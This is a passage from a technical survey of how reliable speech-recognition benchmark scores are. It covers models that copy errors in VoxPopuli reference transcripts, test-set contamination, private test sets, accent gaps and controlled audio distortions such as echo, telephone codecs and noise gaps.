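Even the lower estimate is large compared with the differences between models. The six copying models had error rates of 5.4 to 5.8% on VoxPopuli, and the other models had rates of at least 6.5%. Without the copying, the six would have rates between 5.9 and 6.7%, and the others at least 6.6%. Copying could therefore account for most of the gap between the two groups.

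A gain of 0.9 points on VoxPopuli has a smaller effect on the Open ASR Leaderboard's average over eight datasets, lowering it by about 0.11. In the March 2026 results from Srivastav and colleagues, the top three systems scored 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. Adding 0.11 to the score of the leader, Cohere's model, would bring it to 5.53% and put the model in third place, if the next two systems, Zoom's closed service and a version of IBM's Granite, copied nothing. The study tested neither, so whether they copy is unknown. Any similar gains on the other seven datasets would add to the effect.

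### What sets off the copying

The copying could mean that these models have become worse at recognising certain phrases. If training on VoxPopuli had taught a model to omit "thank you" before "Mr President", it would do so for every speaker. The researchers tested this by keeping the words the same and changing the sound around them.

First they had a speech synthesiser read the corrected sentences in different voices. They discarded any clip that none of the 11 models could transcribe perfectly, so that garbled speech would not count against the models. For the complaint clip, they cloned the original speaker's voice, and five of the six models still left out "Thank you", while the sixth, Parakeet, included it. When the voice was a clone of someone who spoke in the same parliament in 2026, only Phi-4 left it out. With a generic voice, all 11 models wrote the full greeting. Across the whole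 list of errors, the models copied much as they had on the real recordings when the voices were clones of speakers from the test set, and many copied less when the voice was generic.

The researchers then made two edited versions of each real clip. One kept only the disputed words and about one word on either side. The other kept the whole clip and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. The table gives the percentage of wrong references that each model copied. Its last two columns come from further experiments, one on the models' internal workings and one on new recordings.

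| Model | Full clip | Trimmed clip | Conversation added | One layer altered | New 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21 | 12 | 3 | – | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| Parakeet v2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 4 | – | 9 |
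| Moonshine | 6 | 7 | 4 | – | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4 | 5 | 3 | – | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 6 | 4 | – | 14 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | 7 |

Adding conversation after the speaker had finished changed how five of the six models transcribed earlier words in the clip. Adding audio from another VoxPopuli clip did not change the copying. These models process the whole clip before producing any text, so sound at the end can affect the transcript of the beginning.

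The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. It added eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to sentences read in the cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers, which most models had transcribed correctly. Compared with adding conversation, this raised copying by 4 to 10 percentage points for five of the six models. With generic voices, copying rose by less than two points for Phi-4 and Cohere's model and did not rise measurably for the others. VoxPopuli audio can therefore bring the copying back, but mainly when the rest of the clip already resembles the test.

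Trimming the audio also showed that the models could recognise the missing words. In a set of clips that open with a courtesy like the one in the complaint clip, the six models transcribed the courtesy in 0 to 6% of full clips, but in 67 to 100% of cases when the audio contained only the opening. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Granite, can also translate speech directly. When asked to translate the full clips into Spanish, Phi-4 included the courtesy 61% of the time and Granite 39%, although neither ever included it in the English transcript.

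The most direct evidence comes from altering the networks themselves. A recogniser's encoder, the part that processes the audio, turns sound into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. The researchers took 22 new parliamentary clips and made two versions of each, one with VoxPopuli speech added to the end and one with audiobook speech. They averaged the encoder's numbers for the original part of the clips in each version, then subtracted one average from the other. This difference gives a direction in the network's internal space that separates clips followed by VoxPopuli from clips followed by something else. They then removed the component along that direction from a single layer while the model transcribed the real test clips.

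Copying almost disappeared in Cohere's model, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, and fell by a third in Granite. Altering the layer along random directions had no such effect. On these clips, WER fell by 25 to 40% against the corrected references but rose against the original ones, so the benchmark score got worse even though the transcripts had improved. The method had no effect on Phi-4, and in Higgs Audio any change strong enough to affect copying damaged the transcripts as a whole. Adding the component to generic voices raised copying only a little, from 1% to 11% in the clearest case.

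The researchers also collected new recordings of the European Parliament from June 2026, after all the models had been trained, and prepared them the same way VoxPopuli was prepared. The new references contained the same kinds of mistake, including missing courtesies. The results, in the last column of the table, are less clear-cut than those for the complaint clip. The six models copied 14.5% of wrong references on average, down from 22%, but Phi-4 copied as much as before. The five models in the other group rose from about 5% to 11%, perhaps because the new references contain more mistakes that are easy to make from the audio. The difference between the two groups is therefore the better measure, and it fell from 17 percentage points on VoxPopuli to 4 on the new recordings.

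Moderate background noise barely changed overall WER, but it cut copying from 22% to 3% in Canary-Qwen and from 17% to 4% in Parakeet. Copying in Cohere's model stayed at 29%, so some models can still copy on tests made by adding noise to old benchmark recordings.

These experiments suggest that the models can still recognise the affected phrases. The copying mostly disappears on audio that sounds nothing like a VoxPopuli clip, such as a customer saying "thank you" on the telephone. The study shows that some benchmark scores are too high, but not that the models with those scores transcribe other speech worse than their rivals.

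### Possible causes in training

How the models came to copy is unknown. One possible cause is test-set contamination, where test material gets into the training data. The most direct form is training on the test set itself. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found a published recogniser whose description listed the 13-hour All Swiss German Dialects Test Set among the data used for both training and evaluation. Developers rarely disclose this so openly, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination on the Open ASR Leaderboard. They rely partly on using several datasets, so that a suspiciously good score on one stands out.

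Test transcripts can also leak into training data without the audio. Many newer recognisers contain a large language model that was trained on huge amounts of text before any speech. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public collection of such text, for the books read aloud in LibriSpeech. They found the books containing 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances in LibriSpeech's test and development sets, or 62%. For Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, the figure was 32%.

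Finding test sentences in a language model's training text doesn't show that they helped. Existing language models gave leaked sentences slightly higher probabilities than the others, but so did a simple word-sequence model trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences were just more predictable. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained pairs of language models from scratch, differing only in whether the training text included 82 LibriSpeech books that are missing from the Pile. Including the books made the leaked sentences more probable, and including them twice strengthened the effect. Adding 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set instead had much less effect, so the cause was the sentences themselves, not general familiarity with old books.

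Tseng and colleagues then connected the largest language models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to a speech encoder and measured WER over five training runs. On the clean test set, the leak lowered WER on leaked sentences from 3.94% to 3.50%, but WER on unleaked sentences fell almost as much, from 3.96% to 3.61%. On the harder test set, WER on leaked sentences rose slightly, from 6.85% to 6.97%. They suggest that the extra probability was too small to change which transcript the recogniser chose.

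Leaked text alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the copying in the Hume study. It also can't explain why the voice matters, since text contains no information about how a speaker sounds. Lebryk and colleagues found further evidence against this explanation when they replaced the encoder's output for the disputed words with its output for the same words in isolation. Words that the reference had wrongly added often disappeared from the transcript, so part of the mistake was already in the encoder's output, before the stage that writes text. Omitted words did not come back, so the later stage also contributes to the mistake. However, Tseng and colleagues never exposed their recognisers to test recordings paired with transcripts, so their small result is little evidence about that kind of leak.

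For closed models, it is hard to check even whether a benchmark's text was in the training data. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) describes earlier work that found signs of LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM text in GPT-4, but warns that such tests are unreliable because closed models have safeguards against reciting their training data.

A model could also learn a test's transcription style without seeing any of the test. VoxPopuli's training data comes from the same parliament and the same transcribers as its test data, and probably omits courtesies in the same way. Sedukhin and Kostin trained recognisers on one part of a Russian dataset and scored them against both ordinary references and references that accept several valid versions. The two scores changed differently during training, which the researchers attribute to the models learning the dataset's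 labelling style. Some of the apparent improvement did not reflect better recognition, even after normalisation.

Learning the transcribers' habits explains the VoxPopuli results only in part. If it were the whole explanation, the models should also copy mistakes in the references for new recordings from the same parliament, which are similar, but the extra copying there is small. Having the same speakers in the training data doesn't seem to matter either. In the version of VoxPopuli that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the copying models reproduced 22% of mistakes for those speakers and 26% for the rest.

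Developers may also choose between versions of a model by their scores on public tests. Each choice favours whichever version happens to suit the test, even if no test recording enters the training data. Private test sets would make such selection harder. Lebryk and colleagues mention it as one possibility but could not test it.

The amount of training data may also affect how much a model copies, because a small benchmark makes up a larger share of a small training set. Most of the models that copied heavily had learned from less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR, which copied 9% of mistakes, had learned from 40 million. But the models also differ in design, data quality and developer, and with only 11 of them the researchers could not separate these factors.

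The study left out closed commercial services, which include several of the leading systems. Researchers can check copying and spelling from transcripts alone, and the Open ASR Leaderboard now reports both in a "Benchmark fitting" tab. Altering a layer requires the model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat that experiment on a closed service.

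## Do scores carry over to other recordings?

A benchmark that understates every recogniser's error rate on telephone calls can still help a buyer choose, provided the systems that do best on the benchmark also do best on the calls. Optimising for the benchmark can make its ranking unreliable by lowering some models' error rates on it more than others'. The ranking could also change on calls because the speech is different, even among models that have learned nothing about the test.

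The best-known evidence that rankings hold when the test data changes comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of image classifiers on their usual test sets and on images from other sources. For many of these shifts, accuracy on the new images plotted against accuracy on the old ones formed an almost straight line on rescaled axes. The classifiers generally did worse on the new images but kept roughly the same ranking. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for one collection of tissue slides.

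### Restriction of range

Even when benchmark scores reliably predict scores on other recordings, they help little in choosing between systems with nearly equal scores. Appen (2026), a company that supplies speech data, gives the five best public averages on the Open ASR Leaderboard in May as 5.33, 5.42, 5.52, 5.63 and 5.74%, a spread of 0.41 percentage points.

Suppose a recogniser's word error rate (WER) on phone calls is four points more than twice its benchmark WER, and that each system departs from this rule by up to two points because some handle accents or line noise better than others. The table applies the rule to two invented groups of five systems, with the same five departures (+2, −1, −2, +2 and −1) in each group.

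| System | Wide group: benchmark | Wide group: phone | Narrow group: benchmark | Narrow group: phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 5.3 | 16.6 |
| B | 6 | 15 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| C | 10 | 22 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| D | 14 | 34 | 5.6 | 17.2 |
| E | 18 | 39 | 5.7 | 14.4 |

In the wide group, the order on the phone is the same as on the benchmark, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.99. In the narrow group, the benchmark leader comes fourth on the phone, and the correlation is −0.09. The same rule relates the two scores in both groups. In the wide group, differences in benchmark score account for a spread of 32 points on the phone, which is much larger than the two-point departures from the rule. In the narrow group, benchmark differences account for only 0.8 points, so the departures determine the order.

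Statisticians call this restriction of range. Even when the correlation is weak among the leading systems, a buyer can still use the benchmark to rule out a system with a WER of 18%. But a strong correlation across good and bad systems is no reason to prefer a system that scores 5.3% to one that scores 5.7%. How far we can trust a real ranking depends on the size of the departures. The clearest early measurement of these in speech recognition came from OpenAI.

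### Two recognisers at 2.7%

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and compared its largest version with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained first on audio without transcripts and then on LibriSpeech's transcribed audiobooks. Both had a WER of 2.7% on the clean part of LibriSpeech. They then tested both on other datasets, without training Whisper on those datasets' training recordings. The table gives some of the results.

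| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks, harder readers | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TED-LIUM | Prepared talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 |
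| AMI | Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |

Over the 12 datasets from sources other than LibriSpeech, the average WER works out to 31.2% for wav2vec 2.0 and 13.4% for Whisper. (The published averages, 29.3% and 12.8%, also include the harder part of LibriSpeech.) The two models differ by only one percentage point on that harder part, so a more difficult test from the same source gave little indication of the gap on other datasets.

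Radford and colleagues describe the difference with a measure called effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues had introduced in 2020 for image recognition. It compares a model's results on new data with the results one would expect from its score on a reference test. In terms of word error rate,

effective robustness = expected WER on other datasets − measured WER on other datasets

The expected value normally comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary models. A positive result means the model does better elsewhere than expected from its reference score. If wav2vec 2.0 alone served as the baseline for models with a reference score of 2.7%, Whisper's effective robustness would be 31.2 − 13.4, or 17.8 points. In the invented example above, the departures from the rule were at most two points.

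A model that does much worse than others on LibriSpeech can do about as well as them on other recordings. The smallest version of Whisper, with 39 million parameters, had a word error rate of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech, far behind the best models trained on that dataset, but it roughly matched them on the other datasets.

The same study offers an explanation for the claims of human parity on LibriSpeech. Models trained on the dataset matched or beat a human transcriber on its clean recordings but made about twice as many errors as the human on other datasets. The models had trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech, so the test measured how well they had learned that kind of recording, whereas the human, who had no such practice, was tested on applying a general skill to new material.

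Whisper's advantage could have come from the amount of training audio, its variety or the design of the model. Radford and colleagues tested the effect of amount by training a medium-sized Whisper on samples of the full collection. Its average WER on 12 English datasets was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 14.4% with 13,621, 10.9% with 54,486 and 9.9% with all 681,070. Most of the improvement came from the first increase. The experiment didn't vary the variety of the audio, so it can't show how much that contributed.

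Whisper did worse than its rivals when they had trained on recordings from the same source as the test. On the other languages of VoxPopuli, its error rate averaged 13.6%, while three earlier models scored between 8.1% and 10.6%. Whisper had beaten two of those models on multilingual audiobooks, and the study gives no audiobook score for the third. The researchers suspected that VoxPopuli recordings made up much of the rivals' training data. A company choosing a recogniser for parliamentary speeches like those in VoxPopuli would reasonably have picked one of the rivals.

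OpenAI was testing its own product and wrote the normalisation rules after inspecting Whisper's output, which may have favoured Whisper slightly. But the same rules were applied to both models' transcripts, and formatting differences could hardly explain an 18-point gap. The comparison's age is a bigger limitation. Few developers now train a commercial recogniser mainly on audiobooks, so the leading systems of 2026 probably differ less in this respect than these two did.

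### Training on one source and testing on others

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook had already questioned single-dataset scores in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020). They trained recognisers on individual public datasets and tested them on the others. Adding artificial noise and echo to the training audio generally helped models perform better on new sources. A single model trained on the most widely used datasets together was competitive across them. They found that the average WER over a large enough set of benchmarks was a good proxy for WER on noisy real-world recordings. This is the best argument for rankings that average over several sources, such as the Open ASR Leaderboard, although the models tested differed from one another far more than today's leading models do.

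*ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021) tested ten existing recognisers, without further training, on accented and conversational English. It reported the median WER across speakers so that a few very difficult speakers could not dominate the result.

Two of the ten were versions of wav2vec 2.0 of the same size, both trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. They differed in how much audio without transcripts they had heard first. One had heard 960 hours, and the other 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The extra audiobooks lowered median WER on clean LibriSpeech from 2.52 to 2.15%, but they raised it on all five of the other collections:

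- from 6.9 to 7.9% on English read by people with many different first languages
- from 15.4 to 19.8% on English read by speakers from India
- from 18.2 to 20.4% on speeches by non-native speakers in the European Parliament
- from 33.6 to 34.5% on Buckeye, a set of recorded conversations
- from 78.1 to 81.4% on CORAAL

Some of these increases are small, and the study gives no confidence intervals. But the version with the better LibriSpeech score did no better on any of the five.

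Google's commercial service had the worst result of the ten systems on LibriSpeech, at 6.9%, but the best on Buckeye, at 21.9%, where the next best system scored 27.4%. But on CORAAL, which is also conversational speech, its median WER was 58.1%, compared with 31.7% for one of the recognisers from Likhomanenko and colleagues. Riviere and colleagues worked at Facebook, which had built wav2vec 2.0, so they had no commercial reason to favour Google.

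These results show that LibriSpeech scores were a poor guide to accuracy on other recordings in 2021. Testing today's leading models requires new recordings, preferably ones their developers couldn't have trained on.

### Private sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard

The 11 private test sets that Hugging Face added to the leaderboard in May 2026 contain about 30 hours of English from two data companies. Appen supplied seven sets, with about ten hours of Australian, Canadian, Indian and American speech. DataoceanAI supplied four, with nearly 20 hours of American and British speech. About two thirds of the audio is unscripted conversation, and the rest is scripted. Hugging Face lists the hours and accents but not the number of speakers. It publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers can't work out which supplier or accent to tune for.

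According to Appen, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest average WER on the private data in May, at 8.46%. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro followed with 8.81% and Zoom's closed service with 9.12%. The Qwen model was not among the public top five.

Users of the leaderboard can also add the private data to the public average. Doing so moved Zoom's service into first place with 6.24%, and the public leader, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1, dropped one place. Appen says that Zoom's service had been fourth, but Appen's own list omits it, and its March average of 5.47% would have put it third there. Appen takes these shifts as a sign that some models' public scores overstate how well they generalise. A drop of one place is weak evidence for that, but the combined average is also a weak test, because eight of its ten columns are public sets and only two are private, one scripted and one conversational.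 The private averages alone are more informative, and a new model leads on them.

Some of the rise from about 5% to more than 8% comes from models leaving out disfluencies. Most of the private reference transcripts include them, and the leaderboard's normalisation removes "uh" and "um" but not every repeated word or false start. A model that omits these repetitions and false starts will therefore score worse on conversation even if it mishears nothing.

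The private recordings are also better than much of the audio that reaches a voice agent. Appen checked each file's signal-to-noise ratio, among other things, and flagged files for re-recording if they failed. A company can't ask its callers to repeat themselves every time the audio is poor. Hugging Face says it is looking into tests with more realistic noise.

Both suppliers have an interest in the results, because evidence that public data is inadequate makes their own data more attractive. They sell recordings to developers of speech recognisers, as the researcher Wei Chu pointed out in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these particular recordings, but acknowledges that a model trained on similar data from the same supplier could still score higher. Giving the two suppliers equal weight limits that advantage, which is also part of the reason Hugging Face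 keeps the private sets out of the default ranking.

### Held-out conversations

Hume AI, which also ran the copying experiments, collected its own private recordings for RW-Voice-EQ Bench. Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 recognisers on four English sets totalling roughly 17 hours. More than 15 of those hours are two-person conversations from just over 20 recording sessions, which the researchers cut into 14,142 segments. The other three sets are short collections of online video clips, chosen for accents, emotions and background sound. The researchers used the Open ASR Leaderboard's own scoring scripts, so any difference from its ranking comes from the recordings and reference transcripts, not the normalisation.

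ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average over the four sets, at 6.72%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the best open model, at 7.43%. Cohere's open model must therefore have scored above 7.43%, which puts it behind Scribe, although it was ahead of Scribe on the public leaderboard in March. Cohere's model also reproduced VoxPopuli's mistakes the most. That may explain part of the reversal, but so could a difference in how well the two models handle accents and noise.

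The order changed again on the conversations. Scribe, which led on accents, emotions and background sound, came third with 7.32%, behind Qwen3-ASR-1.7B with 6.45% and Google's Chirp 3 with 7.05%. Qwen's model came first on two private collections from different suppliers, both containing a lot of conversation. Ayllon and colleagues suggest that recognisers with a built-in language model handle spoken corrections and colloquial phrasing better, though they did not test this by removing the language model.

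The systems' scores also differed more on the conversations. The top ten had WERs between 6.45% and 8.76%, a spread of 2.31 points, while the top ten on the public leaderboard in March were within 0.63 points of each other. The median over all the systems Hume tested was 9.64%, and the weakest scored 31.54%. Wider gaps between scores make the ranking less sensitive to small quirks of a test.

The order of the top recognisers is still uncertain. Twenty-odd sessions are few independent samples, however many segments they contain, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the recognisers. The gap of 0.27 points between second and third place could easily be chance. Ayllon and colleagues also did not calculate how well the public average predicts their results. They compared ranks across their own four sets, and a drop from first to third is small. Their conclusion that winners on read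 speech are often not the best on conversation goes somewhat beyond this evidence.

Error rates on the video clips varied widely by condition. For the ten best systems, WER was 2.6 to 4.0% on speech with background music and 12.5 to 19.5% on speech with background noise, such as traffic or a crowd. Excited or amused speech had error rates 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points higher than angry or frightened speech. But the clips for each condition had different people saying different things, so these gaps also reflect differences in voice, wording and recording quality.

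The human raters produced the reference transcripts by correcting drafts from speech recognition models. This is faster than typing from scratch, but a rater may miss a plausible mistake in the draft, and a recogniser that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct. At least three people reviewed each clip, which reduces the problem.

Hume has a commercial interest similar to Appen's. Its announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (Hugging Face, 2026), argues that traditional benchmarks increasingly overestimate real-world performance and ends by offering developers custom evaluations.

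### Accents and regions

An average over many speakers can hide a group for whom a recogniser works badly. Hume's accent set has about an hour of audio in 230 clips, ten for each of 23 accents. Google's Gemini model assigned the accent labels, and human raters checked them. All the systems that Ayllon and colleagues compared in detail had a higher WER for non-native speakers than for native speakers. The difference ranged from 2.15 points for Scribe to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro.

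Universal-3 Pro came second on the private data from Appen and DataoceanAI. Those sets are mostly American, British, Australian and Canadian speech, with only about 2.4 of their 30 hours in Indian English, so a large accuracy gap for non-native speakers would barely affect the average. That ranking could mislead a company whose callers mostly speak English as a second language, even though nobody had tuned a model to the test data.

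Many models did worst on speakers from countries where English is widely used as a second language, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The top ten systems had WERs of 6.6 to 13.0% on this group and 4.4 to 7.0% on native speakers. The set has ten clips per accent, which is enough to compare broad groups but far too few to judge any single accent.

Larger collections from India allow finer comparisons. In *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, Bezzam, Banga and colleagues describe Monsoon, a pair of test sets in Indian English and Hindi with 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts. Hugging Face and its partner Voice Arena added them to the leaderboard. Each language has a public part and a private part with no speakers in common. Each segment is labeled with the speaker's region, age, gender, education, occupation and handset. On the Indian English set,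 models with almost identical overall scores differed substantially by region, so the better choice of model depends on where the callers live.

Monsoon includes many speakers rather than long recordings of a few. Recognition errors on the same person's speech tend to be correlated, so using more speakers gives a more precise score for the same number of hours of audio.

Hindi poses an extra problem for scoring because speakers often use English words, which transcribers may write in either Devanagari or Latin script. Josh Talks (2026), an Indian company that runs speech benchmarks, gives the example of "doctor", which people write both ways. Ordinary WER counts one of the two spellings as an error. Monsoon's Hindi references instead list the legitimate spellings of each word, and the scoring program accepts any of them.

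Josh Talks uses a similar method in Voice of India, a private benchmark of 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 languages. Its 36,691 speakers average less than a minute each. According to the company's *Benchmark Report*, its researchers compiled the accepted spellings by hand. The company blames the gap between leaderboard scores and accuracy in production on bad measurement. But its results also differ between districts, and spelling is unlikely to explain those differences because the transcripts already allow for variants.

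Less evidence has been available for African speakers. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a collection of African-accented English from several countries, notes that the leaderboard's public sets consist mostly of North American and British speech. A good average on those sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will recognize a caller in Lagos or Nairobi. The Egyptian and Nigerian sets that Bezzam announced in November 2026 begin to fill that gap. Staff of Liva AI, Hugging Face's partner for the new sets, helped write the announcement, so here too the people presenting the test have a stake in its adoption.

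### A private test with low error rates

Keeping recordings private does not seem to be enough to reveal failures in deployment. Artificial Analysis designed AA-AgentTalk, the private set that makes up half of its index, for voice agents. In February 2026 it reported that Scribe v2 had a WER of 1.6% on this set, followed by Universal-3 Pro with 2.3% and Gemini 3 Flash with 2.5%. Scribe v2 did worse on two public datasets, with 1.8% on the corrected VoxPopuli and 4.1% on the corrected earnings calls.

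The company recruited people to read prompts aloud on their own devices. The 469 clips last between 8 and 109 seconds and total about 250 minutes. Forty per cent of the prompts imitate calls to customer service, receptionists and booking lines, and another fifth imitate instructions to AI agents. The readers represent 17 accent groups. A quarter of the recordings use an assigned manner of speaking, such as fast, quiet, tired or slightly out of breath, and about 30 per cent have background noise. The recordings are more varied than LibriSpeech's, and the prompts contain the vocabulary that agents need to recognise.

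But the speakers were reading from scripts, with the whole sentence in view. They didn't need to search for an order number, decide what to ask for or react to an agent that had just misunderstood. The scripts can include a correction, as in the sample clip where a caller changes "A A C" to "A C C", but the reader knows that it is coming. In real calls, people hesitate in more awkward places and often abandon a sentence halfway through.

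The recording conditions also make recognition easier. About 70% of the clips come from quiet rooms. Readers used a laptop's built-in microphone for 47% of the recordings and a phone for about 19%, though the phone recordings did not necessarily pass through a telephone line. The test supplies complete clips, so it leaves out the errors that arise when an agent cuts off a caller or picks up sound from a television.

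The selection of recordings may have made the set even easier. Artificial Analysis started with about 1,300 recordings and kept 469, making sure that each transcript matched its audio. This check is necessary because mistakes in the transcripts would count as errors even for a system that got every word right. But recordings in which even a person can't be sure of the words are the hardest to match with a transcript, so the check may have removed some of them.

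The low scores are consistent with what the set contains. Withholding the recordings makes it harder to optimise for the benchmark, but it doesn't make the speech more like a phone call, so secrecy alone doesn't reproduce the change from training speech to deployment speech. Buckeye and CORAAL were available to any researcher in 2021 and still exposed large failures, because most of the models had been trained on a different kind of speech.

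Scribe v2's WER was 1.6% on the read prompts of AA-AgentTalk and 7.32% on Hume's conversations, both of which are private sets. Some of the difference comes from the two companies' scoring rules and reference transcripts. Much of the rest probably comes from the speech itself, but the sets differ in speakers, microphones, wording and spontaneity, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each.

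## Controlled changes of sound, speaker and kind of speech

Researchers can find out what makes a recogniser fail by altering the sound of a recording in one known way and running the recogniser on both versions. The words, the speaker and the reference transcript stay the same, so a higher error rate on the altered version must come from the alteration. Mistakes in the reference transcript affect both error rates, so they largely cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

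Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, used this method for the distorted recordings in a benchmark called WildASR. They work at Boson AI, which makes Higgs Audio, and did not test that system. They ran seven recognisers on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean: OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 and GPT-4o Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v1. All the speech came from real people. The benchmark also has sets of speech from children, older adults and people with accents, and sets of very short, cut-off and mixed-language speech. Different people say different things in those sets, so they lack the before-and-after comparison that isolates a cause.

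### Five distortions of the same recordings

The researchers started with read sentences from FLEURS and with conversations recorded by the data company MagicData, 947 clips in all for English. They altered each clip in five ways:

- Echo: they simulated a room in which sound takes 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, so that each speech sound runs into the next.
- Distance: they kept the simulated room the same and placed the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker. Farther away, reflections drown out the direct sound and blur short consonants.
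- Telephone codecs: a codec compresses speech for transmission. They removed all sound above 4,000 hertz and applied either G.711, which landlines and internet calls use, or GSM, from older mobile networks.
- Noise gaps: they inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long.
- Clipping: they flattened the top 40% of the signal's amplitude values, as an overloaded microphone does, and then restored the overall loudness.

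The table gives mean English word error rates across all seven systems. Tay and colleagues also list each system's results on read speech, so the table includes the median and worst rates there.

| English recordings | Conversation, mean | Read, mean | Read, median | Read, worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 19.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 (Nova 2) |
| Echo | 31.9 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.0 (Nova 2) |
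| Distance | 26.0 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 71.0 (Nova 2) |
| G.711 | 20.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 48.3 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| GSM | 22.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Noise gaps | 87.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 (Scribe v1) |
| Clipping | 30.6 | 15.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 (Nova 2) |

Before any distortion was added, the systems made nearly five times as many errors on conversation as on read sentences. That difference of almost 16 points is larger than the effect of any distortion except noise gaps applied to conversation. The two collections also differ in speakers and microphones, so the kind of speech may not account for the whole difference.

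On read speech, most of the large average WERs are high because one system did much worse than the others. The average is far higher with G.711 than with GSM, even though GSM compresses speech more heavily, because Qwen2-Audio's WER rose from 5.8% to 48.3% with G.711. The other six systems averaged 3.8% on the original recordings, 4.2% with G.711 and 4.7% with GSM. Nova 2 similarly raises the averages in three other rows. Without it, the average for distance falls from 15.8% to 6.6%, and the average for clipping from 15.6% to 8.2%.

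For most of these systems, a telephone codec did little harm to English. In the English conversational recordings, error rates rose by an average of 0.6 points with G.711 and 3.0 with GSM. In Korean conversation, however, GSM raised the average character error rate from 19.5% to 47.6%. Background noise and hardware faults can also affect telephone calls. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a benchmark for Ethiopia's most widely used official language, simulates both of these as well as the connection, each at several levels of severity.

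### Noise gaps and the worst clips

Noise gaps added 2.5 points to the average WER on read English but 67.7 points on English conversation. The average character error rate reached 138.7% in Japanese conversation and 140.5% in Korean, so the systems must have inserted a lot of text. In Chinese it was 24.9%.

The conversation results are not broken down by system, so one system could have raised these averages too. If six systems each had a WER of 25%, a seventh at about 463% would produce the English figure. But even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest error rate on undistorted read speech, averaged 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps across the four languages.

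Clip length probably explains part of the contrast with read speech. The public release of Boson AI's *WildASR* (2026) has 10,058 English clips lasting about 30 hours. A thousand are accented speech, and the other 9,058 are exactly enough for 14 versions of 647 clips, which must be the FLEURS sentences. That leaves 300 of the 947 original clips for conversation. The total durations imply that the read clips average about ten seconds and the conversational ones only about two. If so, the same bursts of noise, up to two seconds in total, briefly interrupted a long read sentence but roughly doubled the length of a short conversational remark. A few invented words also raise the error rate of a short remark much more than that of a long sentence.

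Long stretches without speech are known to make recognisers invent text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests nine recognisers on altered audio. It explains that noise and echo make speech harder to hear but leave its timing intact, whereas inserted silence and blanked-out audio contain no speech to transcribe, so the recogniser relies on which words usually follow one another. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from WildASR's noise-gap clips, in which the speaker said "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" and the recogniser returned "other things about her that look like a".

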